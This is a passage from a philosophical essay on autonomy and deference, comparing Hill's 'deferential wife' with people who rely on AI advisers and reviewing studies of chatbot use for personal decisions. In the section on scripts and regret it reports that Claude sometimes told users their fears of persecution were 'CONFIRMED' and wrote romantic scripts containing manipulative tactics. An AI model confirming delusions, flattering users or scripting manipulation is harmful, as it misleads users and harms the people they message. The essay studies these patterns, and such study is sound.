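Christman's 1991 conditions are harder to apply to Clara. She seems minimally rational, nothing obviously inhibited her reflection, and she attended to every conversation without resisting. It is less clear that she attended to the development of her new values, since a person can follow each conversation without noticing how her values are changing over many of them. If someone had shown her in January how she would be living in June, she might have objected, but by April she might not have minded. Beth changed overnight, so it was natural to ask whether she would have resisted the evening before. Clara changed gradually, and Christman's wording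 doesn't specify which point in the change to use when asking whether she would have resisted.

The 2009 version depends on what Clara would think now, given an adequate description of how she changed. She has an advantage over almost everyone who had an ordinary education, because she can keep a complete record of her conversations with the system. She could reread the January conversations and ask whether she still accepts the result. But if she asks the system to summarise and interpret the record, it will be helping to review its own influence. Christman's examples of distortion don't clearly cover this, since an honest adviser raises questions rather than suppressing them. His requirement of varied conditions is more helpful, because it gives a reason to find out what Clara thinks after two weeks away with her sister and without the system.

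Weimer describes a version of Alice who decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. He treats this decision as a separate attitude that she must also be able to review, for instance if her husband becomes an addict himself. Clara might similarly rely on the system to tell her when to rethink her priorities. That could be sensible, but if she learned that an update had changed how it weighs work against leisure, she should see this as a reason to stop relying on it for that purpose. If she wouldn't, she has lost some control over her values, even if she acquired them well.

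The slowness of the change does not make the values Clara's own. Dr Z took years to change Bill, and Metz (2025) describes how people can unlearn agency in cults and abusive relationships, which work through social contact. Nor does speed make a change alien, or religious converts and new parents would lose themselves overnight. A slow change gives a person the chance to object while she still holds her old values. Beth never had that chance, but Clara had it most evenings, and it was worth something if an objection would have changed the conversation. If she had said in February that she missed the choir, a system that weighs reasons by how much they matter to her decision would have had to take that into account.

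Clara's chance to object was worth less as the months went by, because the conversations were also changing what she would think worth objecting to. Her early reactions are therefore especially good evidence of whether her new values are her own. If she raised doubts in January and February and the system answered them with reasons she can still recognise as good, those values have a strong claim to be hers. The claim is weaker if she raised none because she was tired and the conversation was pleasant, even if the system gave her the same advice.

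## The deferential wife: a person who always yields to another's judgment

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented the deferential wife in a 1973 essay on servility. Unlike Clara, who could have objected to what the system told her, the wife never objects to anything her husband wants, and she is happy with this arrangement. She is the closest human precedent for willing and total reliance on an adviser.

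Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, quotes most of Hill's description. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city so that he can have a better job, and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests, values or ideals of her own, and ranks any she does form below his. She does not defer in exchange for his giving way on other matters. She tells feminists she agrees that women are at least the equals of men in mind and body, but thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She says that nobody is trampling on her rights and that she is "quite glad, and proud" to serve.

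Hill (1991), in the reprinted essay *Servility and self-respect*, is puzzled that the deferential wife seems morally defective, even though nobody else seems entitled to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests. He looks for an answer in Kant's remarks about respect for persons and in the unfashionable idea that people have duties to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), he traced her servility to confusion about her rights, including how a person can waive them and when she forfeits them. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, describes the fault as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights as a human being. A person may not know that she has this equal status, or may value it too little.

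Hill's charge is moral and doesn't settle whether the wife's decisions are her own. It also doesn't apply to everyone who yields. A woman might know that she had an equal claim to choose which city they live in, care about that claim, and still let her husband choose.

### Integrity and critical deference

Writing in 1985, Marilyn Friedman thought that the wife's mistake was to satisfy her husband's wishes without assessing them by her own principles. The wife becomes an accomplice in whatever he is pursuing, which threatens her moral integrity. Marcia Baron, writing the same year, thought the wife's mistake was that she never critically examined her reasons for deferring.

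Suppose the husband wants to drop an old friend from the guest list because the friend has lost his money. Friedman would ask whether the wife considered if this was a decent way to treat the friend. Baron would ask whether she had ever considered why her husband should decide such things. The wife could satisfy Baron but not Friedman if she concluded, after serious thought, that her husband understands people better than she does, and then dropped the friend without considering whether that was decent.

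Friedman's worry is easiest to see when deference harms someone else. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson 2018) discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who dismisses the Jewish staff because his employer asks him to. Stevens has duties to the staff as well as any he has to himself.

### Three accounts that let her through

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett argues that none of the usual theories can reliably explain why the wife would lack autonomy. To keep the problem clear, he assumes that nobody threatens her and that she isn't making the best of bad options, though he thinks most real women in her position are.

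On an endorsement account, the deferential wife's decisions are plainly her own, because she wants to be moved by her husband's wishes and is satisfied with wanting it. If something is wrong, a defender of endorsement has to explain why her approval should carry less authority than other people's, which is difficult when the theory treats approval as the source of authority.

Her responsiveness to reasons is harder to judge. If the new city would be bad for her health, she might well recognise this as a reason to stay and tell her husband so. If he still wanted to go, she would go. Yet an observer could easily understand this pattern, and she would presumably refuse if he asked her to hurt a child, so she probably passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. She would do worse on a test like Susan Wolf's, which requires an ability to recognise what is truly valuable. Natalie Stoljar similarly holds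 that the wife is not autonomous because false norms of womanhood motivate her. Garnett replies that a person, like a country, may be self-governing even if badly governed. Anyone who denies that the wife is autonomous because her values are false needs to explain why seeing the truth is part of self-rule, as well as a good thing.

Whether a history-sensitive account counts the wife as autonomous depends on how she became deferential, which Hill doesn't say. If her husband had trained her for years to doubt herself, Mele and Christman would have grounds for concern. But she may have learned deference the way other children learn honesty, from parents and teachers who believed in it. A critic would then need to explain what was wrong with her upbringing that isn't also wrong with everyone else's.

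Some philosophers are willing to call her autonomous. Friedman herself, in a 2003 book, defended a "content-neutral" account, on which a person can be autonomous whatever she values. She warned that a more demanding theory would lead people to see more of their neighbours as failures at personhood. Christman thinks that if a competent woman accepts subservience out of sincere, reflective religious devotion, denying her autonomy amounts to silencing her. Daventry is not persuaded by this appeal to respect. Nobody accuses Frankfurt of disrespecting the unwilling addict by calling him unfree, and to use the appeal against a theory, one must already know who deserves to count as autonomous, which is what the theory is supposed to establish.

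### Answering in one's own voice

Andrea Westlund proposed a different test in 2003, arguing that deference is compatible with autonomy only if the person holds herself answerable to other people's criticism. Jackson quotes a conversation Westlund invented to show how the deferential wife fails this test. A friend asks the wife why she is moving to Minneapolis. She says that it is a great career opportunity for her husband, that he must have thought it through, and that it is what he really wants. She ends with "I just want him to have what he wants; that's all." Every reason she gives refers back to him, which Westlund calls deep deference. By contrast, someone who always defers to her mother might give her own reason for doing so, explaining that her mother is wise and loves her, and that she does better by listening.

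The reason needn't be a good one. Westlund's other character, an extreme anti-feminist, also defers to her husband, but she takes questions about her deference seriously and defends it, for instance by citing the Bible. Westlund counts her as autonomous.

Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains that the wife may be capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but doesn't expect it of herself. She hears a challenge as addressed through her to someone else. By contrast, an answerable person feels that she owes a response to legitimate questions, and accepts that she may not have a good one.

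Westlund's test fits the wife in the Minneapolis conversation better than it fits the woman Hill described. Hill's wife readily tells feminists that serving one's family is a woman's proper role, and she doesn't cite her husband's wishes. If she would discuss that view seriously, she is hard to tell apart from the anti-feminist, but if she repeats it whatever anyone says to her, Westlund's verdict stands.

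Jackson also objects that a kind man who has never thought of being cruel might be as baffled as the wife if someone asked him to justify his kindness. Jackson suggests that answerability rests on a more basic awareness that one has a choice. The wife would agree that she was the one who moved to Minneapolis, but it had never occurred to her that she could stay. Westlund could accept much of this, since the kind man may well find an answer once someone makes him think about it.

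Westlund's and Paul Benson's theories are among several "relational" accounts, which make a person's dealings with other people part of what autonomy is or depends on. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, argues that a person can hold herself answerable only if she regards herself as competent to answer for what she does and worthy of doing so. On his view, autonomy therefore requires some self-trust and self-respect. Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt could destroy a person's autonomy, and adds that too much confidence could do so too, by closing her mind to criticism. But she is reluctant to require any particular opinion of oneself. The wife thinks her interests matter less than her husband's but is proud of how well she plays her part, so it is unclear whether she has too little self-worth or merely an odd source of it. For Westlund, holding oneself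 answerable is already a form of self-respect.

### Deference as a way of being ruled

Garnett thinks a deferential person loses some autonomy however well she can defend her deference. He takes from Marina Oshana the idea that governing oneself includes not being governed by anyone else. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat someone's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about.

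When the wife draws up a guest list, her husband's preferences are her reason for inviting these people, rather than a help in noticing some other reason. If he had preferred different guests, she would have had an equally strong reason to invite them. A robber's threat likewise gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her money, and would give her an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he demanded that. Nobody threatens the wife, but she treats her husband's wishes as the victim has to treat the robber's, so she is under his rule.

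Garnett has to show that this doesn't condemn everyone who listens to a doctor or loves a relative. He imagines a patient whose doctor recommends medicine X. The patient then sees an email in which the doctor admits that she has a grudge against him, that she wants him to take X because it will harm him, and that she thinks Y is the better treatment. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y, because he defers to her judgment about his health and not to her wishes. Love differs from deference in a similar way. A daughter may take in her elderly father because it is best for him. If she knows that he would be better off in a care home, and takes him in only because he wants to come, she is obeying him.

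The wife has chosen her deference, and Garnett doesn't deny that the choice may be fully autonomous. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists in wartime and can no longer leave her post. Both have what he calls second-order autonomy, over the kind of life they lead, but have given up some first-order autonomy within it. He illustrates this loss with a young man who wants to be an architect but takes over the family farm because he believes sons should do as their fathers wish. He never thinks he chose wrongly, but he often imagines life as an architect. Similarly, a novelist who freely decides to use someone else's plot is less fully the author of the book. On this view, the wife is more autonomous than someone acting under threat and less autonomous than someone who acts for reasons other than another person's wishes. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or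 Procedural Autonomy*, tries to ease the conflict by treating autonomy as something that develops over time and into the future, which leaves more room for periods of deference.

Of these accounts, Garnett's best explains the mixed reaction many people have to the wife, but it covers only deference to what another person wants. He says that deferring to someone's judgment can also undermine autonomy, but leaves the question of when it does to a theory of testimony. In Westlund's conversation the wife defers in both ways, since she also assumes that her husband has thought the matter through.

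### Replacing the husband with an AI adviser

The gap in Garnett's account matters because people who rely on an AI system mostly defer to its judgment. The husband has interests of his own, such as his career and the guests he wants to see, but an AI adviser that meets the five conditions for manipulation-free counsel has none and recommends what it judges to be best for the principal.

This changes some of the verdicts. Joan, who promised to do whatever an AI system recommended, doesn't think her interests count for less than the system's. She thinks it looks after them better than she does, so Hill's complaint about servility doesn't apply to her. Nor, it seems, does Garnett's argument, because she is like the patient who trusts a doctor. We can test this by adapting the email example. Suppose Joan learned that the company behind the system had altered its recommendations to sell more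 of its products, and that the unaltered ones were available. If she switched to those, she had been deferring to the system's judgment all along, but if she kept following the altered ones because she had promised to obey, she would be letting the company's wishes rule her. The same could be true of someone who treats a recommendation as an order, as some users seem to when they address a chatbot as their master.

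Friedman, Baron and Westlund object instead to something missing in the wife's own thinking, which can be missing whether or not anybody benefits. *The Abnegated Self*, a paper on people who seem to transfer their agency to something outside themselves, allows that they may give it up to external pressures or an idea as well as to a person. Friedman's complaint may be even stronger when the adviser is an AI system. Stevens could at least say that Lord Darlington shared the blame for dismissing the servants. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that even an AI system capable of ethical deliberation could not bear responsibility, so people could not hand their moral judgment over to it. If Yang is right, a manager who sacks someone on a system's advice could not share the blame with the system itself.

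A person can also follow an adviser every time without deferring to it. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, formal dinners and a traditional marriage, and who marries a man who wants his wife to live that way. She does everything he asks, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. Similarly, someone might instruct an AI system to plan for her retirement by the sea at fifty-five, and take all its advice because the advice serves that plan. If the system began recommending that she stay in the city, she would change its instructions.

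The husband has one wife, while an AI adviser may have millions of users. The number of users doesn't affect whether any one of them endorses her reliance or can answer for it, but it may affect how often anyone asks her about it. The wife has a friend who wonders why she is moving. If the same adviser had persuaded the friend too, she might never have wondered. Westlund accepts that a person may be answerable without ever being challenged, and would count such a person as autonomous. So the verdict stays the same, but the user and her friends may never find out whether she is answerable.

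The adviser's ability to give reasons on request could help people like the wife as well as harm them. A doctoral dissertation, *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, concludes that the best way to help deferential people without disrespecting them is to engage them in dialogue about their reasons, and an AI system could do that at any hour. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that a machine designed to prompt reflection can substantially improve someone's autonomy when the people around her are oppressive, though they caution against equating it with a human relationship. If the wife asked such a system about Minneapolis, it might ask what she would miss, which her other advisers may never have done.

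But being able to get reasons on request also makes deference easier to hide. Garnett points out that deferential people are often good at citing independent reasons for what they do, and may have got those reasons from the person they defer to. What matters is whether those reasons motivate them. An AI system can give a principal excellent reasons for anything it recommends, and she can repeat them to anyone who asks. With such reasons, the wife in Westlund's conversation would answer differently, but she would have made her decision in the same way.

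### Ruth explains herself to her brother

Suppose Ruth's brother phones to ask why she is leaving the warehouse. She says the AI told her to take the other job. He asks what is better about that job, and she says the AI compared everything. He reminds her how fond she is of her team. "The AI didn't mention that," she says. When he asks whether the team matters to her, she offers to forward him the AI's answer.

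In a second version, she says that she has been asking the system about money for a year. For the first few months she also did the sums herself, and the system was right more often than she was. She would never have worked out the pension alone. She will miss her team, but she wants the extra pay. When he asks what would have put her off, she says, "Nights, because of Dad."

The second Ruth still hasn't compared the pensions, and she relies on the system as heavily as the first does. But she can explain why she relies on it and for what, and her explanation includes things she cares about. She satisfies Baron because she has examined her reasons for deferring, and Westlund because she treats the questions as addressed to her. Friedman might still object that if the rival firm treats its drivers badly and Ruth cares about that, the system's good record on pensions doesn't excuse her from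 thinking about the drivers.

The first Ruth sounds like the wife, with the system in the husband's place, because she has stopped consulting her own concerns. But she isn't putting anyone's interests above her own, since the advice was for her benefit, and on Garnett's account nobody need be ruling her. She may have stopped because of the kind of self-doubt that worries Benson. A year of good advice gives her grounds to doubt her arithmetic, but no grounds to think she is the wrong person to ask whether she will miss her team.

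There could be a third Ruth, who gives the most impressive answer. She says the pay is higher, the pension is better and the commute is shorter. Then her brother tells her that the firm has just closed its pension scheme to new staff. The second Ruth would want to check this before she resigned. The third says there are bound to be other reasons, and by the evening the system has given her some. These reasons may be good, but she would have taken the job without them.

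One phone call would be weak evidence about any of them. Westlund doesn't think autonomous people must justify everything they do to anyone who asks, and Ruth may simply want to get her brother off the phone. Garnett says it can take a long time to learn which considerations a person really follows, and that this may be hardest in one's own case. Ruth could look through her own record for occasions when a reason failed and she changed her mind, or when she turned down a recommendation because of a concern the system had not raised. If she finds none in a year of advice on her flat, her knee, her job and her brother, the advice may simply have been very good, and she could find out by questioning the next recommendation before she accepts it.

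## Personal decisions and messages handed to chatbots

Ruth could search a year of her own conversations for a recommendation she had turned down. Researchers have done something similar with far more of other people's conversations, but they knew much less about each person than Ruth knows about herself.

Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors published the largest such study, *Who's in Charge?*, in January 2026. Two of the four worked at Anthropic. The study covers 1.5 million conversations that people held with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise what groups of conversations had in common.

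### Inauthentic judgments and misaligned actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. By values they mean the principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Her value judgment is inauthentic if talking to a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Her action is misaligned if she still wants to protect the forest but has a chatbot write her public comment to save time, and the comment misstates her position.

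Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has potential for value-judgment distortion when the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and for action distortion when she largely delegates actions that involve her values. Doctors have the same sort of potential over their patients, because they control prescriptions and explain what is wrong, but this potential does harm only if a doctor acts against what the patient considers her interests. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a user was harmed. The researchers counted a distortion as realised only when the user said something that revealed it, for instance by expressing regret.

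One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that had anything moderate or severe in them, and more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. One level is a wide margin on a four-level scale. A disagreement between mild and moderate falls within it, but changes the share of conversations rated "moderate or severe", so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

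Severe potential was rare. The most common severe form was potential for reality distortion, in which a chatbot confirms delusions or supplies invented information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Rates differed widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The overall rate was low in large part because software development made up roughly 40% of all use.

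Realised distortion was rarer still. The models detected realised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations (about 270 of the 1.5 million), realised reality distortion in 0.048%, and no realised distortion of value judgments. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The zero for value judgments is especially hard to interpret, because someone whose judgment has shifted may no longer see anything to complain about.

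### Scripts, regret and approval

The most common form of action distortion was complete scripting, in which the chatbot wrote ready-to-send messages on personal matters. In one group of conversations, many of them 50 to 100 exchanges long, Claude wrote users' romantic messages, chose the emojis and recommended how many hours to wait before sending. Users replied "perfect" to these scripts and came back for more.

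In a group of about 50 cases, users regretted sending scripted or coached messages to love interests, relatives and former partners. Their reactions included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These phrases come from summaries written by a language model and illustrate what users wrote rather than quoting it exactly, so their wording is weak evidence. Many of the messages had also gone badly, ending in rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel.

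Some of these users had an adviser that did not meet the five conditions for manipulation-free counsel. Claude sometimes told people that their fears of persecution were "CONFIRMED", and some of its romantic scripts included manipulative tactics to use on the other person. Falsehood and flattery explain a loss of autonomy without a theory of deference. Scripting is more useful evidence about deference, because a chatbot can write an honest message at the user's request and she may still feel afterwards that the message was not hers.

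The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share fell well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that action or value-judgment distortion had actually occurred, but it stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues think the high ratings may expose a weakness in training chatbots on short-term preferences, but allow that the ratings "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer".

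In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Asking to be told

The ratings show what people thought of the answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies requests by whether the user treated the chatbot as an oracle, meaning an authority on subjective personal questions. It distinguishes four tasks and gives each an oracle role and an alternative that leaves the judgment to the user.

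| What the user is trying to do | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understand herself or someone else | Interpreter: asks whether a text means that a friend is upset | Contextualizer: asks for several ways to read the text |
| Judge whether something is right or fair | Evaluator: asks whether her manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: asks what bears on whether it was fair |
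| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: asks for a plan for the evening | Strategist: asks for some options for the evening |
| Write something | Ghost-writer: asks for a text saying she can't come | Editor: asks for help making her own draft warmer |

A language model assigned the roles, and two human annotators agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers first ran the model on about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller one from 2026. Most prompts did not ask a personal question. Among those that did, more than 90% of requests about what something meant, or whether it was right, asked for a verdict, while requests for help with choosing or writing split roughly evenly between the oracle and non-oracle roles.

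Public collections may not resemble private use, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that analyses a person's own chat history and gives them a report. Fifty-two Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters donated their results, which covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily. Requests for decisions and interpretations grew, while requests for options shrank. The chatbots also changed during those years, so growing dependence among users may not fully explain the trend.

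Most donors misjudged how they used chatbots. Before seeing their reports, they ranked their uses by frequency, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, though it was the most common use, and asking for help with weighing a judgment second, though it was the second least common. After seeing their reports, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate, 35 expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on chatbots less in this way. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

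Some of that discomfort may come from the labels. The report called oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", and few people would choose to see themselves in the first description. The researchers took care, though, not to suggest any harms beforehand. The donors also had mixed views on how much they used AI, with 25 saying it was about right and 23 saying it was more than they would like.

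Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask these questions because they are talking to a machine. They had 520 people discuss an uncertain decision about work or relationships. Some knew they were talking to an AI system, and the rest believed they were talking to another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The supposed human was also a language model, instructed to play a person, so some of the gap may reflect how it replied.

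A chatbot's own behaviour also affects how people address it. In logs from a three-week trial with 1,015 people, oracle requests were slightly more common among those whose chatbot had a slant than among those whose chatbot was balanced (about 5.5% against 4.4%). The rate was nearly the same whether the chatbot always took the user's side or always challenged her, so making chatbots argue with users is not a simple way to reduce deference.

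### How much judgment, and how much control

The wording of a request doesn't always show what someone is handing over. In one of the ghost-writing examples in *LLMs as Oracles*, a student asks for an email to her professor requesting an extension because she is ill. She has already decided to ask and supplied the reason. Someone else could ask for five options, which counts as a non-oracle request, and take whichever comes first.

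Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, summarises a classification based on how much judgment the user delegates and how much epistemic control she keeps, meaning control over the knowledge on which the result rests. He treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", records of how a user and a system divided the work of knowing and judging. His case studies are automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts by public authorities. In both, the interface and the institution's description of the task can hide how much judgment the system has taken over.

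The two scales can diverge in personal decisions. A woman who pastes three texts into a chatbot and asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative knows far more about him than the chatbot does, but she is delegating nearly all the judgment. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain two treatments, and then chooses according to how she wants to spend the next year, may be unable to check the explanation but makes the judgment herself. Mühlhoff argues that such use is defensible only if the chatbot remains a tool, with the person controlling the knowledge base, judging independently, and able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication".

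This standard was developed for teachers and officials, who owe their pupils and the public a justification, and it is demanding when applied to private life. It is too strict as a test of basic autonomy, because the patient who cannot check the explanation would fail it, as would nearly everyone who trusts a surgeon. The requirement that a person be able to justify her decision applies more easily to personal decisions, and it resembles Westlund's idea of answerability.

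### Whether people follow the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial to find out whether people who ask a chatbot for advice then follow it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,302 people in a representative British sample each spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also gave advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

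People followed advice somewhat less when their problem was very severe, but 62% of them still reported following it, and the stakes of the advice had no detectable effect. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. That inference is doubtful as it stands, because good advice about a serious problem is at least as worth following as good advice about a trivial one, and the trial's safeguards filtered out the few harmful replies. Ignoring the stakes is a fault if people also fail to check serious advice more carefully, but the trial did not measure whether they do.

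The advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. This is disappointing for chatbots as counsellors, but it has no bearing on whose decisions these were.

The 75.6% also doesn't measure lost self-government. Someone whom a chatbot told to ring her sister may have been meaning to do so all month, and the trial did not record what she would have done without advice. She may also have misremembered, or told the researchers what she thought they hoped to hear. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a chatbot, talked to another person or got no advice before making real decisions about donating money. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy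 and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were much the same in all three groups. The two results are compatible, since the British participants had brought a problem they wanted help with, whereas people asked to donate may already know roughly how generous they are. Still, the donation experiment is a reason not to treat trust or reported compliance as proof of influence.

### Whether reasons make a difference

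People who follow advice may do so because its reasons convince them or because the adviser recommended it. Several experiments on moral advice try to separate these by varying the reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), also published as *Justification optional*, reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,269 people that compared moral advice given with and without an argument. Participants accepted both equally readily, and did so too when they believed the adviser was human. The researchers suggest that any advice offers "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma", and that chatbots make it easier to get.

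In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report three studies of advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, such as who gets the last slice of pizza. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the same advice equally persuasive when it came from a language model. In the second, whether a model had earlier given people sensible advice or irrelevant and inappropriate advice did not affect how persuasive they later found it. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, while patently absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to each response separately, and do so as long as the advice seems good enough.

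The second study is relevant to Owen, the credit officer. His deference could count as a response to reasons if he would stop deferring when he learned of the system's mistakes. Participants in this study had seen their adviser's mistakes for themselves and were no less persuaded. But the dilemmas were small, and participants may have thought that bad advice on one topic was little evidence about a recommendation they could assess for themselves.

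The third study is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. The reasons for offering a partner the last slice are obvious, so people who received a bare recommendation may have supplied them themselves. Good reasons from the chatbot would then add nothing, and both groups would be thinking for themselves. That could also explain why absurd reasons would put people off, since they would remind people that the recommendation was open to question. To distinguish this explanation from deference, an experiment would have to use dilemmas in which most people miss the best reason.

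Direct counterarguments can change people's answers. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several others. After reading a language model's case for the other side, 32% reversed their judgment on one version and 37% on the other. The study had no group that read human counterarguments, and a reversal may be a considered change of mind or giving in. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) ends with the concern that giving reasons may make an AI system look unbiased and ethically expert, so that people overlook their own emotional and cultural responses. If so, high agreement with well-argued advice could be a sign that people are neglecting those responses.

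### Which moment counts as endorsement

Tess, an invented user, has been seeing someone for a year. At eleven one night she asks a chatbot to write a message ending the relationship. The draft is truthful and kind. She answers "perfect" and sends it. In the morning she rereads it and thinks that it wasn't her.

On an endorsement account, whether the message is Tess's depends on which of her attitudes counts. If it is the one she had when she pressed "send", the message is hers, and her regret in the morning matters no more than regret about buying an expensive coat. If her later attitude counts, it remains unsettled whether the message is hers. A warm reply on Friday might make her glad she sent it, but it is hard to believe that a message sent on Tuesday could become hers on Friday.

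A better reply is that her later attitude is evidence about her earlier one. "Perfect" may have meant that the prose was good, or that she was relieved to be done. She may have endorsed sending whatever the chatbot wrote without considering whether she wanted to say this to him, much as Joan endorsed her policy of obedience without endorsing the sale of her boat. On this reading, her attitude in the morning shows that she had approved of less than she seemed to, but it doesn't change whose decision it was.

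Regret can only play this role if it is of the right kind. People can think "I shouldn't have ended it" about decisions that were entirely their own, while "Those weren't my words" comes nearer to disowning the act. The signs Sharma and colleagues looked for include both kinds, and since many of the regretted messages had gone badly, disappointment with the outcome may account for part of what they found. Asking people whose scripted messages were well received whether the words felt like their own would help to separate the two kinds of regret.

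Thumbs-up ratings are even weaker evidence. A rating shows that someone liked a conversation, not how they regard their own motives. The ratings also came from different conversations, so they don't show that any one person approved at first and regretted it later. Cheng and colleagues found a similar division between preferences expressed at the same time. They retrained some models to give less oracular answers and had 200 people compare these with the original answers. People preferred the original, more direct answers, but when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained models' answers. The study didn't ask which of the two preferences each person would rather act on, which an endorsement theorist would want to know.

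The measure in *Who's in Charge?* is close to an endorsement test. Like Watson's theory, it compares what someone does with what she values. *Who's in Charge?* states that deference need not be disempowering, and that a person can lose a skill without being disempowered as long as she still judges and acts by her values. It also states that its definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. Someone who follows a chatbot in everything therefore counts as fully empowered if her resulting actions all fit her values, even if she would have followed bad advice just as readily.

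The match is not exact, because the measure also requires accurate beliefs. Users who adopted a conspiracy theory, ended relationships over it and remained pleased with the chatbot can therefore count as disempowered, although an endorsement account that looks only at their attitudes gives no grounds for objection. The definition also requires a person's authentic values, which the researchers could not observe, so they used regret expressed in the same conversation as a proxy. In practice, the 0.018% counts people who changed their minds and said so before they left, which excludes Tess, who closed the window at eleven.

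The donors supplied better evidence of endorsement than either ratings or regret, because they gave their opinions after seeing an analysis of how they had been using AI, which nearly all of them accepted as accurate. The half who then said they used AI about the right amount were endorsing a habit they could now describe correctly.

### What the other two accounts would record

On a reasons-responsiveness account, whether the decision was Tess's own depends partly on whether a good reason not to send the message would have stopped her. Suppose her boyfriend's mother had died that week, and Tess knew but had not told the chatbot. She might have noticed that the draft was written as if nothing had happened and put it away, or she might have sent it anyway. The record of the actual night, when nobody had died and she sent a message, would be the same either way.

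Transcripts can still supply some evidence, since users who add a fact that the chatbot lacked, rewrite a sentence or reject a draft are showing that they respond to reasons. Such pushback was uncommon in the Claude conversations, though users resisted more often over actions than over moral verdicts. Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who accepts a good draft without comment may have had nothing to object to. An experiment could settle more. Volunteers could bring a message that they really needed to write and receive a draft containing something they had reason to reject, such as a promise they could not keep. The researchers would count how many noticed, and tell everyone about the flaw before anything was sent. The moral-advice experiments come close to this design, but they vary the adviser's arguments while the facts of the dilemma stay the same. They also compare groups,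 whereas whether Tess's message was hers depends on which reasons would have changed her own response.

A history-sensitive account needs a record of more than one conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell a user who had tested the chatbot for months from one who had turned to it in a crisis. But they found that about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and that realised distortion was more common among vulnerable and dependent users. One donor in *LLMs as Oracles* described a similar pattern, tending to let AI make decisions during stressful periods and to work things out unaided once life returned to normal. Ruth relied on AI in the same way during her bad winter, but her habit continued afterwards.

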